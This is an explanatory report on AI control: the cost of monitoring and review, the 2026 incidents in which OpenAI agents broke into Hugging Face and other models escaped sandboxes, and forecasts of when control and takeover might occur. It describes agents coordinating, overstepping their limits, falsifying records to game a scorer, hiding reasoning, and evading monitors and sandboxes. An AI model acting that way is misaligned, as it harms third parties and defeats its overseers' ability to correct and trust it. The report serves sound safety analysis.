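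The bill stays this low because the AI investigators read only what a light first check flags. If that check costs a fraction *a* of the monitored compute, and the investigators read a fraction *f* of the work at a relative cost of *b*, the overhead is

$$a + f\,b.$$

For example, if a light check cost 1% as much as the work itself, and investigators read the 19% of the work it flagged at the same cost as producing it, the total overhead would be 20%. If a more capable model's honest work looked stranger and the light check flagged twice as much, the overhead would rise to 39%, which would be unpleasant but which a company could probably tolerate. Computing costs also grow in proportion to the work, so a company with ten times as many agents would pay ten times as much for monitoring and have about ten times the output to pay for it.

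### Delays and an offline web

Tighter environments also slow research. OpenAI said they brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't quantify either. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. In August, a significant number of those involving Astra were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because that work might reduce the need for control.

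That summer, the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a second halt to frontier training, from 20 September to 1 October. The two halts lasted about 25 days in total. If a competitor's models kept improving at the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated for cyber tasks, with time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, they could handle tasks about 13% longer after 25 days. OpenAI's actual loss may have been smaller, because other research continued, or larger, because delays in one project hold up others.

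In October OpenAI announced that it had built an "offline world" of saved web pages in which its frontier models could learn to browse, search and use applications. According to ETV Bharat, the company says training and most testing don't need the live internet. But UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how well this works compared with training on the real web. Saved pages may be good enough for learning to find a fact, but they are likely to be less useful for learning to deal with a website that changes in response to the model's actions.

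Cutting off the data centres would disrupt work far more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom UNN cites, said that research teams would more or less have to move into the data centres. He doubted that the security benefit would justify the disruption for a company that did this alone. An OpenAI security engineer said that thousands of researchers are constantly creating and changing training environments, which need access to many tools and resources. How disruptive a restriction is therefore depends heavily on whether it applies only to the models or also to the people who work on them.

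The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that in November the company accepted that its new safety processes would slow releases, but said they would make it more confident that it could proceed safely.

### Oversight demand, capacity and the gap

People are the scarcer resource. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to oversight when AI does more of the research and development behind new AI systems. It defines oversight as understanding that process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and oversight capacity is how much the company could provide with its people, expertise and tools. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and the oversight the company actually achieves.

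A company's staff can do much less review than they have the capacity for. Suppose a company's AI research needs 1,000 hours of review a week, and its staff could provide 800 but actually do 500. Hiring could supply 200 of the 500 missing hours, but the other 300 are missing because the company chose to use that time for something else.

Chan and colleagues expect automation to narrow the gap in some ways and widen it in others. It could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, and agents leave detailed logs of their work. Companies can also watch agents continuously, whereas human employees would find constant monitoring hard to accept. But agents produce more work to review, and people may struggle to understand their results. A company might also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain could stop knowing the code well enough to spot errors. Researchers might also spend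 the freed time making models more capable, which would increase the demand for oversight.

The most direct measurement they propose is to count the defects in past AI-generated work, with separate counts for work that people reviewed closely and work that they barely looked at. This takes more effort than their other measures of oversight. A company could start by recording how its researchers spend their time and listing what its AI systems may do without approval.

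### Why full review caps the benefit

Code shows how human review can become the bottleneck. Suppose checking a piece of AI-written code takes a fifth as long as writing it by hand. If the AI writes a share *s* of the code and people check a fraction *f* of that share, each hour of staff time produces

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+0.2\,f\,s}$$

times as much code as it did without AI.

| Share of code the AI writes | Output per staff hour if people check all of it | Output if they check 10% of it | Advantage of checking less |
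|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 95% | 4.2 times | 14.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 99% | 4.8 times | 34 times | 7 times |

With full review, output cannot rise above five times its old level, however fast the model writes. The advantage of checking less also grows as the AI takes over more of the work. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May, which would put the company near the first row, where full review limits output substantially but bearably. In the last row, a company that reviewed everything would give up most of what the model could do.

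The formula leaves out the time people spend giving instructions and later repairing faults that a check would have caught. Including both would reduce the advantage of checking less. But a fifth may be too optimistic for a superhuman model's code, because a reviewer might need longer to understand it than to write a simpler program that does the same job.

### Reviewing 30,000 agents

A company that doesn't have people review every action might still have them review a small sample. Suppose it has 30,000 agents running around the clock, and each takes one action a minute, such as editing a file or running a command. That makes 43.2 million actions a day. Reviewing 1% of them at two minutes each would take 14,400 hours a day. If each person reviews for 1,500 hours a year, the company needs about 3,500 reviewers, or one for every eight or nine agents. At $150,000 each, they would cost about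 $525 million a year.

The estimate depends heavily on how long each review takes. The company would need 880 people if a review took 30 seconds, but 17,500 if it took ten minutes. Ten minutes is more realistic for an action that makes sense only in the context of the previous hundred.

A random 1% sample would also catch only 1% of the attacks that consist of a single action. It would detect repeated misbehaviour much more reliably. If the agents misbehaved in the same recognisable way 500 times, the chance of sampling at least one case would be above 99%. So 3,500 reviewers could learn a good deal about how the company's agents usually behave, but they would provide almost no protection against a rare disaster.

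### What AI reviewers would need to do

AI could also do the reviewing. Chan and colleagues suggest that automated oversight tools could be cheaper than people, and perhaps better. If AI reviewers read all 43.2 million daily actions and passed one in 100,000 to people, staff would have 432 cases a day to review. At half an hour each, that would take only about 53 people.

That saving depends on the AI reviewers raising very few false alarms. If they wrongly flagged one honest action in 1,000, the company would need more than 5,000 people to investigate about 43,000 cases a day. The company could raise the threshold for an alarm, but the reviewers would then miss more attacks.

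False alarms can also stop work. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively rule out a problem within 30 minutes. This is a good rule because, when staff are unsure, it delays the research instead of letting a possible attack continue. But it also gives a busy research team a reason to want fewer alarms, and the easiest way to get them is to make the monitor less sensitive.

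AI reviewers also have to be able to judge a stronger model's work, which they can't always do, and they mustn't cooperate with that model. People therefore have to check the reviewers. If they examine 1,000 randomly chosen approved actions and find nothing wrong, then by the arithmetic for control evaluations, up to about 0.3% of approved actions, or roughly 130,000 a day, could still be harmful. Planting known attacks and counting how many the reviewers catch would be more informative, and Chan and colleagues recommend tests of this kind.

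AI reviewers can therefore solve most of the staffing problem, but the company then needs evidence that they are reliable, and gathering it also takes a lot of resources. OpenAI has reserved what it calls "substantial compute" for continuous red-teaming of its research environments.

### Competition and the willingness to pay

A company could accept quite burdensome control measures if its competitors did too, since nobody falls behind if everyone loses two weeks. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. According to InfoCom, the company complained that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Anthropic has also accepted a six-week delay to the early training of new models, though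 it said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

OpenAI's complaint that its precautions are expensive is plausible, though it also supports the company's case for rules that would bind its competitors. Outsiders notice when a product is late, but they can't easily see whether a company's staff reviewed 10% of its code or all of it. A company under pressure is therefore likely to cut the checks that outsiders can't observe. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general filed a lawsuit in November alleging that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on the claim.

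But cutting back on control can cause more delay than it avoids. Both of OpenAI's halts followed containment failures, so some of the delay came from having too little control beforehand. Fear of another halt gives a company a selfish reason to pay for better safeguards, at least against failures it would notice. It gives much less reason to pay for protection against quietly corrupted research, which might not interrupt anyone's work for years.

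## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was the most serious of several cases that year in which models got past the limits their developers had set. As far as anyone knows, most of the models were trying to do well in a test, and none was trying to escape human control. The cases may show that developers had neglected basic safeguards, or that models are already close to defeating good ones.

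### The July breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problems back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate it from them. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed both problems in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident didn't understand how significant these problems were.

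On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI staff rebuilt it and restarted the company's hacking tests. Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, the day OpenAI says it finished the rebuild, and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents then gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. A security alert exposed them on 19 July, 54 days after they first reached the internet.

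Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, an internal research model it had never planned to release, and paused some training. It also began requiring monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tools.

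*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers. They mainly wanted to learn about the automated scorer, because they believed it would check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI says its scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. The investigation corrected the early explanation, repeated by Fortune (2026), that the agents were looking for the answers.

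Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also notes smaller corrections. OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, and said that Astra wasn't involved and that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular were separate.

### The other cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and in July Anthropic announced that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access on. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The oldest model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was probably real, while a newer research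 model stopped when it realised this. Two models are too few to show that newer models generally behave better.

The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, or about one affected run in 12. At that rate, a developer who did 50 similar runs would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one unsanctioned action. thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* reports that the institute found comparable rates of attempted cheating in its tests, 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So models overstep their instructions fairly often, though they rarely do as much damage as in July.

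Containment also failed outside tests. thezvi describes a model that OpenAI's staff were using internally, which kept trying to break out of its sandboxes and often succeeded. OpenAI took the model offline while developing new safeguards.

In September, another containment failure led OpenAI to halt frontier training for a second time. OpenAI then cut its frontier models off from the live internet. The September failure is especially informative because it came after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in response to the July breach.

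### Were the safeguards just switched off?

Several of the measures that might have stopped the July agents weren't running. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, so it tested them without many of the protections in its public products.

| Safeguard | State in July | What OpenAI concluded afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions and software around the model | Not used | They can cut the tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold |
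| Automatic review of actions | Not used | It would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Not running on these tests | It would have alerted security staff over a day before the breach |
| Sandbox | Tested and in use | Agents got through by using flaws nobody knew about |
| Passing on warnings | Partly failed | Some early signs should have led to a faster response |

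The 2026 failures are good evidence of poor practice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. At Anthropic, the models didn't have to break out. Because control measures weren't properly used, these failures don't show how capable a model such measures could catch.

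But OpenAI probably somewhat overstates what the missing safeguards would have done. It considered the monitoring system it had in late August. By then it had used hindsight to make a monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and it doesn't say how much of that improvement had reached the deployed system. The independent investigation also didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so the claim that monitoring would have given a day's warning comes only from OpenAI.

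The monitors would also have had an unusually easy task, because the agents wrote openly about attacking a third party and even about faking their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning. A monitor that could have caught these agents might do much worse with a model like Astra, which often writes down less of its reasoning.

Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. If it had applied directly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would have remained. The attack depended on cooperation, and seven agents might never have found one another, but a single agent started the main message board.

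The sandbox failure is harder to attribute to carelessness, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox. The agents also got around the repairs almost immediately, although the staff who made the repairs didn't yet understand the wider problem. After the September failure, when OpenAI had been working on the problem for weeks, its own testing agents still found flaws in nearly all the remaining services.

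Commenters on Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) asked why OpenAI hadn't tested its models on machines with no connections. OpenAI had left the sandbox connected to shared services so that models could install software they needed, a small example of trading some containment for usefulness. A sealed machine would have made this attack far harder, but it would also have limited which tests the company could run.

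Poor practice also affects how well control works. A developer estimating the risk from a model should include the chance that someone forgets to turn on a monitor or doesn't pass on a warning, just as an engineer estimating the risk of a reactor accident includes the chance that an operator leaves a valve closed. The chance of such lapses needn't rise with the model's ability, but the damage from each one probably does. A lapse that lets a weak model look up an answer online might let a strong one take over a cluster.

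So poor practice explains the monitoring failures well, but the boundary failures less well. The cases show that by mid-2026 a tested sandbox with some connections to shared services was not enough on its own to contain OpenAI's strongest models. They don't show how capable a model must be before a full set of well-run safeguards would fail, because nobody was running such a set in July.

### How close was it to a takeover attempt?

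Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself, gave three lectures in November 2026 on the risk of an AI takeover, which he considers high. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that republished the lectures, he thinks the July events followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt, but without agents that saw people as obstacles to overcome and had the ambition to take over fully.

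Agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found one another and divided up the work. They broke into another company, and agents later gained control of machines that supported OpenAI's test environments. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board during the attack joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, so they weren't innocently following instructions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that AI safety researchers had always expected misalignment to look like this, with an AI pursuing the goal it was given in ways nobody wanted.

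The conspiracy was fairly disorganised, though. Agents blocked one another's work, and some refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong. A few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. By the morning of 12 July, all the main organisers' runs had ended, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. Agents that wanted lasting power would have needed to keep their organisers running.

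The missing aim also matters because an agent that sees people as obstacles has a reason to hide from them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, but whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter records, their goal was to fool the automated scorer. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and such hiding is what would make a hostile model difficult to control.

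On the other hand, control is supposed to work whatever the model's goals. Agents with no apparent aim of taking over gained full control of an OpenAI cluster, so hostile agents with the same skills could presumably have done so under the same safeguards. They would probably also have been more careful to avoid the alert that exposed the July agents. This is the best case for taking Christiano's comparison seriously, but the evidence concerns the safeguards OpenAI had running in July, not the best ones it could have used.

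Cotra, who helped with the investigation, went further. Writing in a personal capacity, she said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the publicly known cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In a typical earlier case, a single agent had edited a test so that it would pass. Her comparison conveys how much had changed, but nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards a takeover. The remaining steps might be much harder, or they might require little more than a different motive. Cotra leans towards the second view because she thinks the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

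Recovery might also be harder next time. In July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases Christiano as saying that people might struggle to recover from a similar incident involving a far more capable model, partly because a company might not be able to afford to undo the damage. thezvi suggests several ways a future incident could still end well. For example, the model might take its reward and lose interest in the cluster, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. A developer can't count on the model losing interest, so a good deal depends on people noticing in time.

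### What about the failures nobody noticed?

We know only about the cases that somebody detected. The July agents crashed a service, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and attacked a company with its own security staff. Despite this conspicuous activity, they had been reaching the internet for weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look.

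The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of cases besides the famous ones, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Better logs would help people count the failures they notice, but would still miss any that go undetected.

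How much we can learn from a clean record depends on how likely the company is to notice each failure. The arithmetic is the same as for a red team's clean run. Suppose a company notices half of all careless failures, each independently of the others. It would have only about a 3% chance of missing all of them if there were five, so finding none is decent evidence that there were few. But if it notices only 1% of well-hidden failures, it would still have about a 5% chance of finding none if there were 298. A company could therefore have a good record of catching models that cheat clumsily while knowing almost nothing about models that hide their cheating well.

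The July agents also had a very different goal from a hostile model's. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task kept trying riskier things. A hostile model would have no reason to take such risks over an impossible test question, and could wait for a better opportunity. The number of incidents in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how often a hostile model would attack or how often it would succeed.

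Even the noisy attack was difficult to investigate. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They couldn't read them all themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

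## When do people expect control to stop working?

Nobody knows when control will stop working, but several researchers have estimated how capable a model would have to be for control to fail, or how soon that might happen. A developer can use a capability level to decide when to stop relying on a safeguard, even if a model reaches that level much earlier or later than expected. Estimating a date also requires forecasting how fast models will improve.

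Some of the estimates are about when control measures will stop working, while others are about when superintelligence or an AI takeover will come, which could be well after the measures have failed.

### How capable would a model have to be?

In *AI Control Safety Cases*, Korbak, who works on control at the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that safety cases based on control can work for current and near-future systems but may not scale to superintelligence. His reason is that human red teams couldn't discover every attack a superintelligence might use. The institute describes the scale behind this conclusion, which runs from models that can't scheme competently to models that scheme vastly better than people. In *How to evaluate control measures for LLM agents*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues expect developers to need increasingly sophisticated control measures as agents become more able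 to cause harm on their own.

Korbak's level is the limit of the evidence, and the safeguards may fail at a different level. They might still work at Korbak's level, or they might have already failed against a weaker model that found one attack the red team missed.

Others expect the safeguards themselves to fail. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, quotes a researcher who thinks models smarter than people will be able to trick them. At that point, the researcher said, many existing schemes "sort of go out the window". The sources also said that the best unreleased models are already difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or write a deceptive cover story. These models don't yet far surpass people in virtually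 every field, so if the sources are right, control runs into serious problems before models reach that level.

The sources are worth taking seriously because they know about models that outsiders can't examine. But alarmed employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter about safety, so you can't tell much from the number of sources about what most of their colleagues think. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

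Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute who helped write the paper on evaluating control measures, expects a "phase shift" when models go from human level to superintelligence. In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded in June 2026, he pointed out that all of the AI companies' data comes from before that shift. He gave an example from around 2022, when he worked on a Google DeepMind model called Sparrow. The team had trained it mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they trained it on some poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

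Sparrow's problem was with its training, but safeguards could have a similar problem. A monitor that catches 99% of attacks by models below human level has proved reliable only against such models. Irving thinks the companies' mix of training, AI-assisted oversight and close monitoring could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will. He also notes that developers who accidentally build a weak model can try again, but a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

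Irving says he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. According to Irving, Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. If Amodei is right, the capability level at which control would fail matters less, because fewer models will try to defeat it.

### Do developers have a threshold?

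OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release of Astra in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. But the level is based on how much harm a model could do, which is little evidence of whether a monitor would catch it. A model could reach the level while its monitors still worked well, or hide its reasoning perfectly while staying below it. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

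Anthropic has a threshold for the speed of progress, which it calls "dramatic acceleration". thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought in November that Anthropic had already crossed it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised an analysis of where the company stands against its own policy. Control evaluations go out of date sooner when models improve faster, but a developer can't use a speed threshold to identify which model its monitors will fail to handle.

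OpenAI's exploratory third tier comes closer, since it covers models that monitoring can't reliably catch evading control. But a company would find it hard to confirm that a model had reached this tier, because the monitoring it would normally use to check would be unreliable.

A developer could instead set a threshold for the monitor, such as no longer relying on it if it misses more than one in 100 attacks planted by the newest model. OpenAI's September guidelines take a similar approach to test recognition. This kind of threshold doesn't require a forecast, but it is only as good as the planted attacks.

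### How soon might it happen?

Christiano said in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge on Earth, as people are now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

An OpenAI Foundation board member expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research behind new AI. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* reports that he thinks AI made greater advances in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and that he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He also expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so that they will have to rely on AI to check AI. Developers train models to get high scores,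 and penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

Christiano gave more specific numbers in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from the same month. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and the chance of a takeover in that year at closer to 10% than 1%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply about a 30% chance of a takeover that year if superintelligence arrives. This estimate is very rough, because the first figure assumes that developers don't slow down and the second doesn't. He expects better grading in training to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

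Christiano would put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He calls any such figure a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model to produce it and no set of similar past events to compare with.

A takeover is also much more extreme than a failure of control, since models could quietly ruin years of safety research without taking over. For a developer that uses control measures, the chance that those measures fail seriously must therefore be at least as high as the chance that its models take over.

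According to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, is very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within an even shorter period, three to twelve months. Someone can be very worried about an event and still think it unlikely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, for example, thezvi calls it realistic but unlikely that people will lose control of the future during 2027.

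In June, Irving expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, or between mid-2028 and mid-2029. He found a rapid transition plausible because models were already broadly capable at software engineering and AI research. But he also accepted that it could take 10 to 20 years, and hoped it would.

According to the public-affairs broadcaster TVW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable takeover and that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, since AI will mediate all the information people receive. His view doesn't imply a capability level or a date at which control measures would fail, and they could fail even if he is right about takeovers.

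TVW also spoke to Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligence built with current methods to go catastrophically wrong. Scher cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance that the technology kills everyone at about 10%. It is hard to infer much about control from that figure, since a researcher might give a low number because they trust the safeguards or because they expect never to need them.

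### From a level to a date

To turn a level into a date, someone has to choose a starting point and a rate of improvement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safeguard holds until models have a time horizon of 167 hours, about a working month. If the best model has a horizon of *h* hours today, and horizons double every *τ* months, the safeguard lasts

$$t=\tau\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{167}{h}\right)$$

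months. Starting from 16 hours, as METR measured for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon needs 3.4 doublings.

The safeguard would last about 24 months if horizons doubled every seven months, the rate METR originally found for 2019 to 2025. In January, METR (2026) used a revised set of tasks and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the safeguard would last 10 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, at which the safeguard would last 13.5 months. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model, the safeguard would fail in January 2027 at the fastest rate and in March 2028 at the slowest.

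The starting point matters as much as the rate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in the messier work of real research. OpenAI's own figures support this. *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, these rates imply a 50% horizon of about three hours.

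The table shows how many months the safeguard would last from different starting points. The middle two starting points come from METR's measurement of Mythos Preview and the low end of its confidence interval, and the last is the high end of that interval.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 17 | 23 | 41 |
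| 8.5 hours | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| 16 hours | 10 | 13.5 | 24 |
| 55 hours | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The answers range from five months to almost three and a half years, though everyone in the table agrees on the level at which the safeguard fails. One of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol counts successful cheating as success, and it would mean that the safeguard had already failed by June 2026.

The level also makes a large difference. If the safeguard held until models could do tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours), it would last 20 to 49 months, starting from 16-hour tasks and depending on the rate.

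None of these results is a forecast, because no experiment has shown that any safeguard fails at 167 hours. Time horizon may not be the right measure for most safeguards. A sandbox fails when a model finds a way out, and finding one might take a skilled person an afternoon or a year, depending on the sandbox.

The rate of progress might also change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR estimated, after an 11-week investigation, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is based on an index of benchmark scores, so it doesn't convert directly into a doubling time for horizons. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck to further progress.

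Even a mild acceleration adds up over time. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Models starting from 16 hours would then reach a working month after 12 months and a working year after 21 months, compared with 13.5 and 28 months if every doubling took four months.

Naam thinks the benchmarks also exaggerate the rate of improvement, though his case for this is weaker than his case for a lower starting point. He says OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts predicted. But agents' success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, and their success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Under the same assumption about task length as before, this means the 50% horizon doubled every four or five months, close to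 the benchmark rate. The two claims could both be true, since they cover different periods and success rates.

### Why nobody is well calibrated

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day, but a permanent loss of control can happen at most once, and there may be nobody scoring forecasts afterwards. Smaller failures of control could provide more outcomes, but only if people notice them.

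The closest substitute is people's record of forecasting AI progress, which has been poor, with errors in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps including an eight-hour time horizon by August. Progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than usual. thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

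Cotra also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that in January she expected the best model at the end of the year to have a time horizon of about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR had measured a model at about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than her 60% range for the end of the year. thezvi quotes Christiano as saying that his own most obvious mistake has been expecting things to move more slowly than they did. These errors might be a reason to move current estimates earlier, but a few forecasters surprised by the same year of progress don't show how large the correction should be.

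The measurements behind these forecasts are uncertain. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The doubling time also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes. In August 2025, Greenblatt calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, both much longer than the 89 days METR found for 2024 onwards with its new tasks. Later models account for some of the difference. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

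The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were partly reacting to the same information. Christiano said METR's findings about Anthropic had changed his mind about how quickly things could go, and the AI Futures Project also updated its forecasts in response. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If METR misinterpreted it, several of the November estimates would be wrong for the same reason, and outsiders can't easily check METR's interpretation.

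EleutherAI, a research organisation, built a quantitative model of whether people will retain control of advanced AI. The organisation warns that several parameters are too uncertain for the model to identify a likely outcome, and recommends using the model to find out which uncertainties matter most.

### One date or several?

Control may stop working at different times for different tasks, because models don't improve at every task at once. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A developer that relied on models being bad at AI research would already be wrong about some parts of the job but not others.

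METR's November tests showed a similar divide. Newsroom America reports that models kept improving at tasks with answers a computer can check, but METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The largest uncertainty in Irving's forecast is whether this gap will last.

Suppose a model has a 16-hour time horizon for breaking into computers but only a two-hour horizon for subtle research sabotage, and both double every four months. The sabotage horizon would take three doublings, or a year, to reach 16 hours. A safeguard that fails at the same horizon for both kinds of attack would therefore hold against sabotage for a year longer.

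When control stops working also depends on how well people design the safeguard. Irving gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate could choose when to call a vote. Johnson watched senators come and go and called the vote when enough of his opponents were out of the chamber. He was unusually good at this, but he could do it only because the rules let him choose the time. A fixed voting time would have removed his advantage even if no one else became a better politician.

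A company that fixes this kind of weakness in its safeguards could keep them working against more capable models, while a competitor with the same model and worse rules would lose control sooner. If the monitor fails first, the companies may not find out when their other safeguards fail.

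## What is meant to take over when control no longer suffices?

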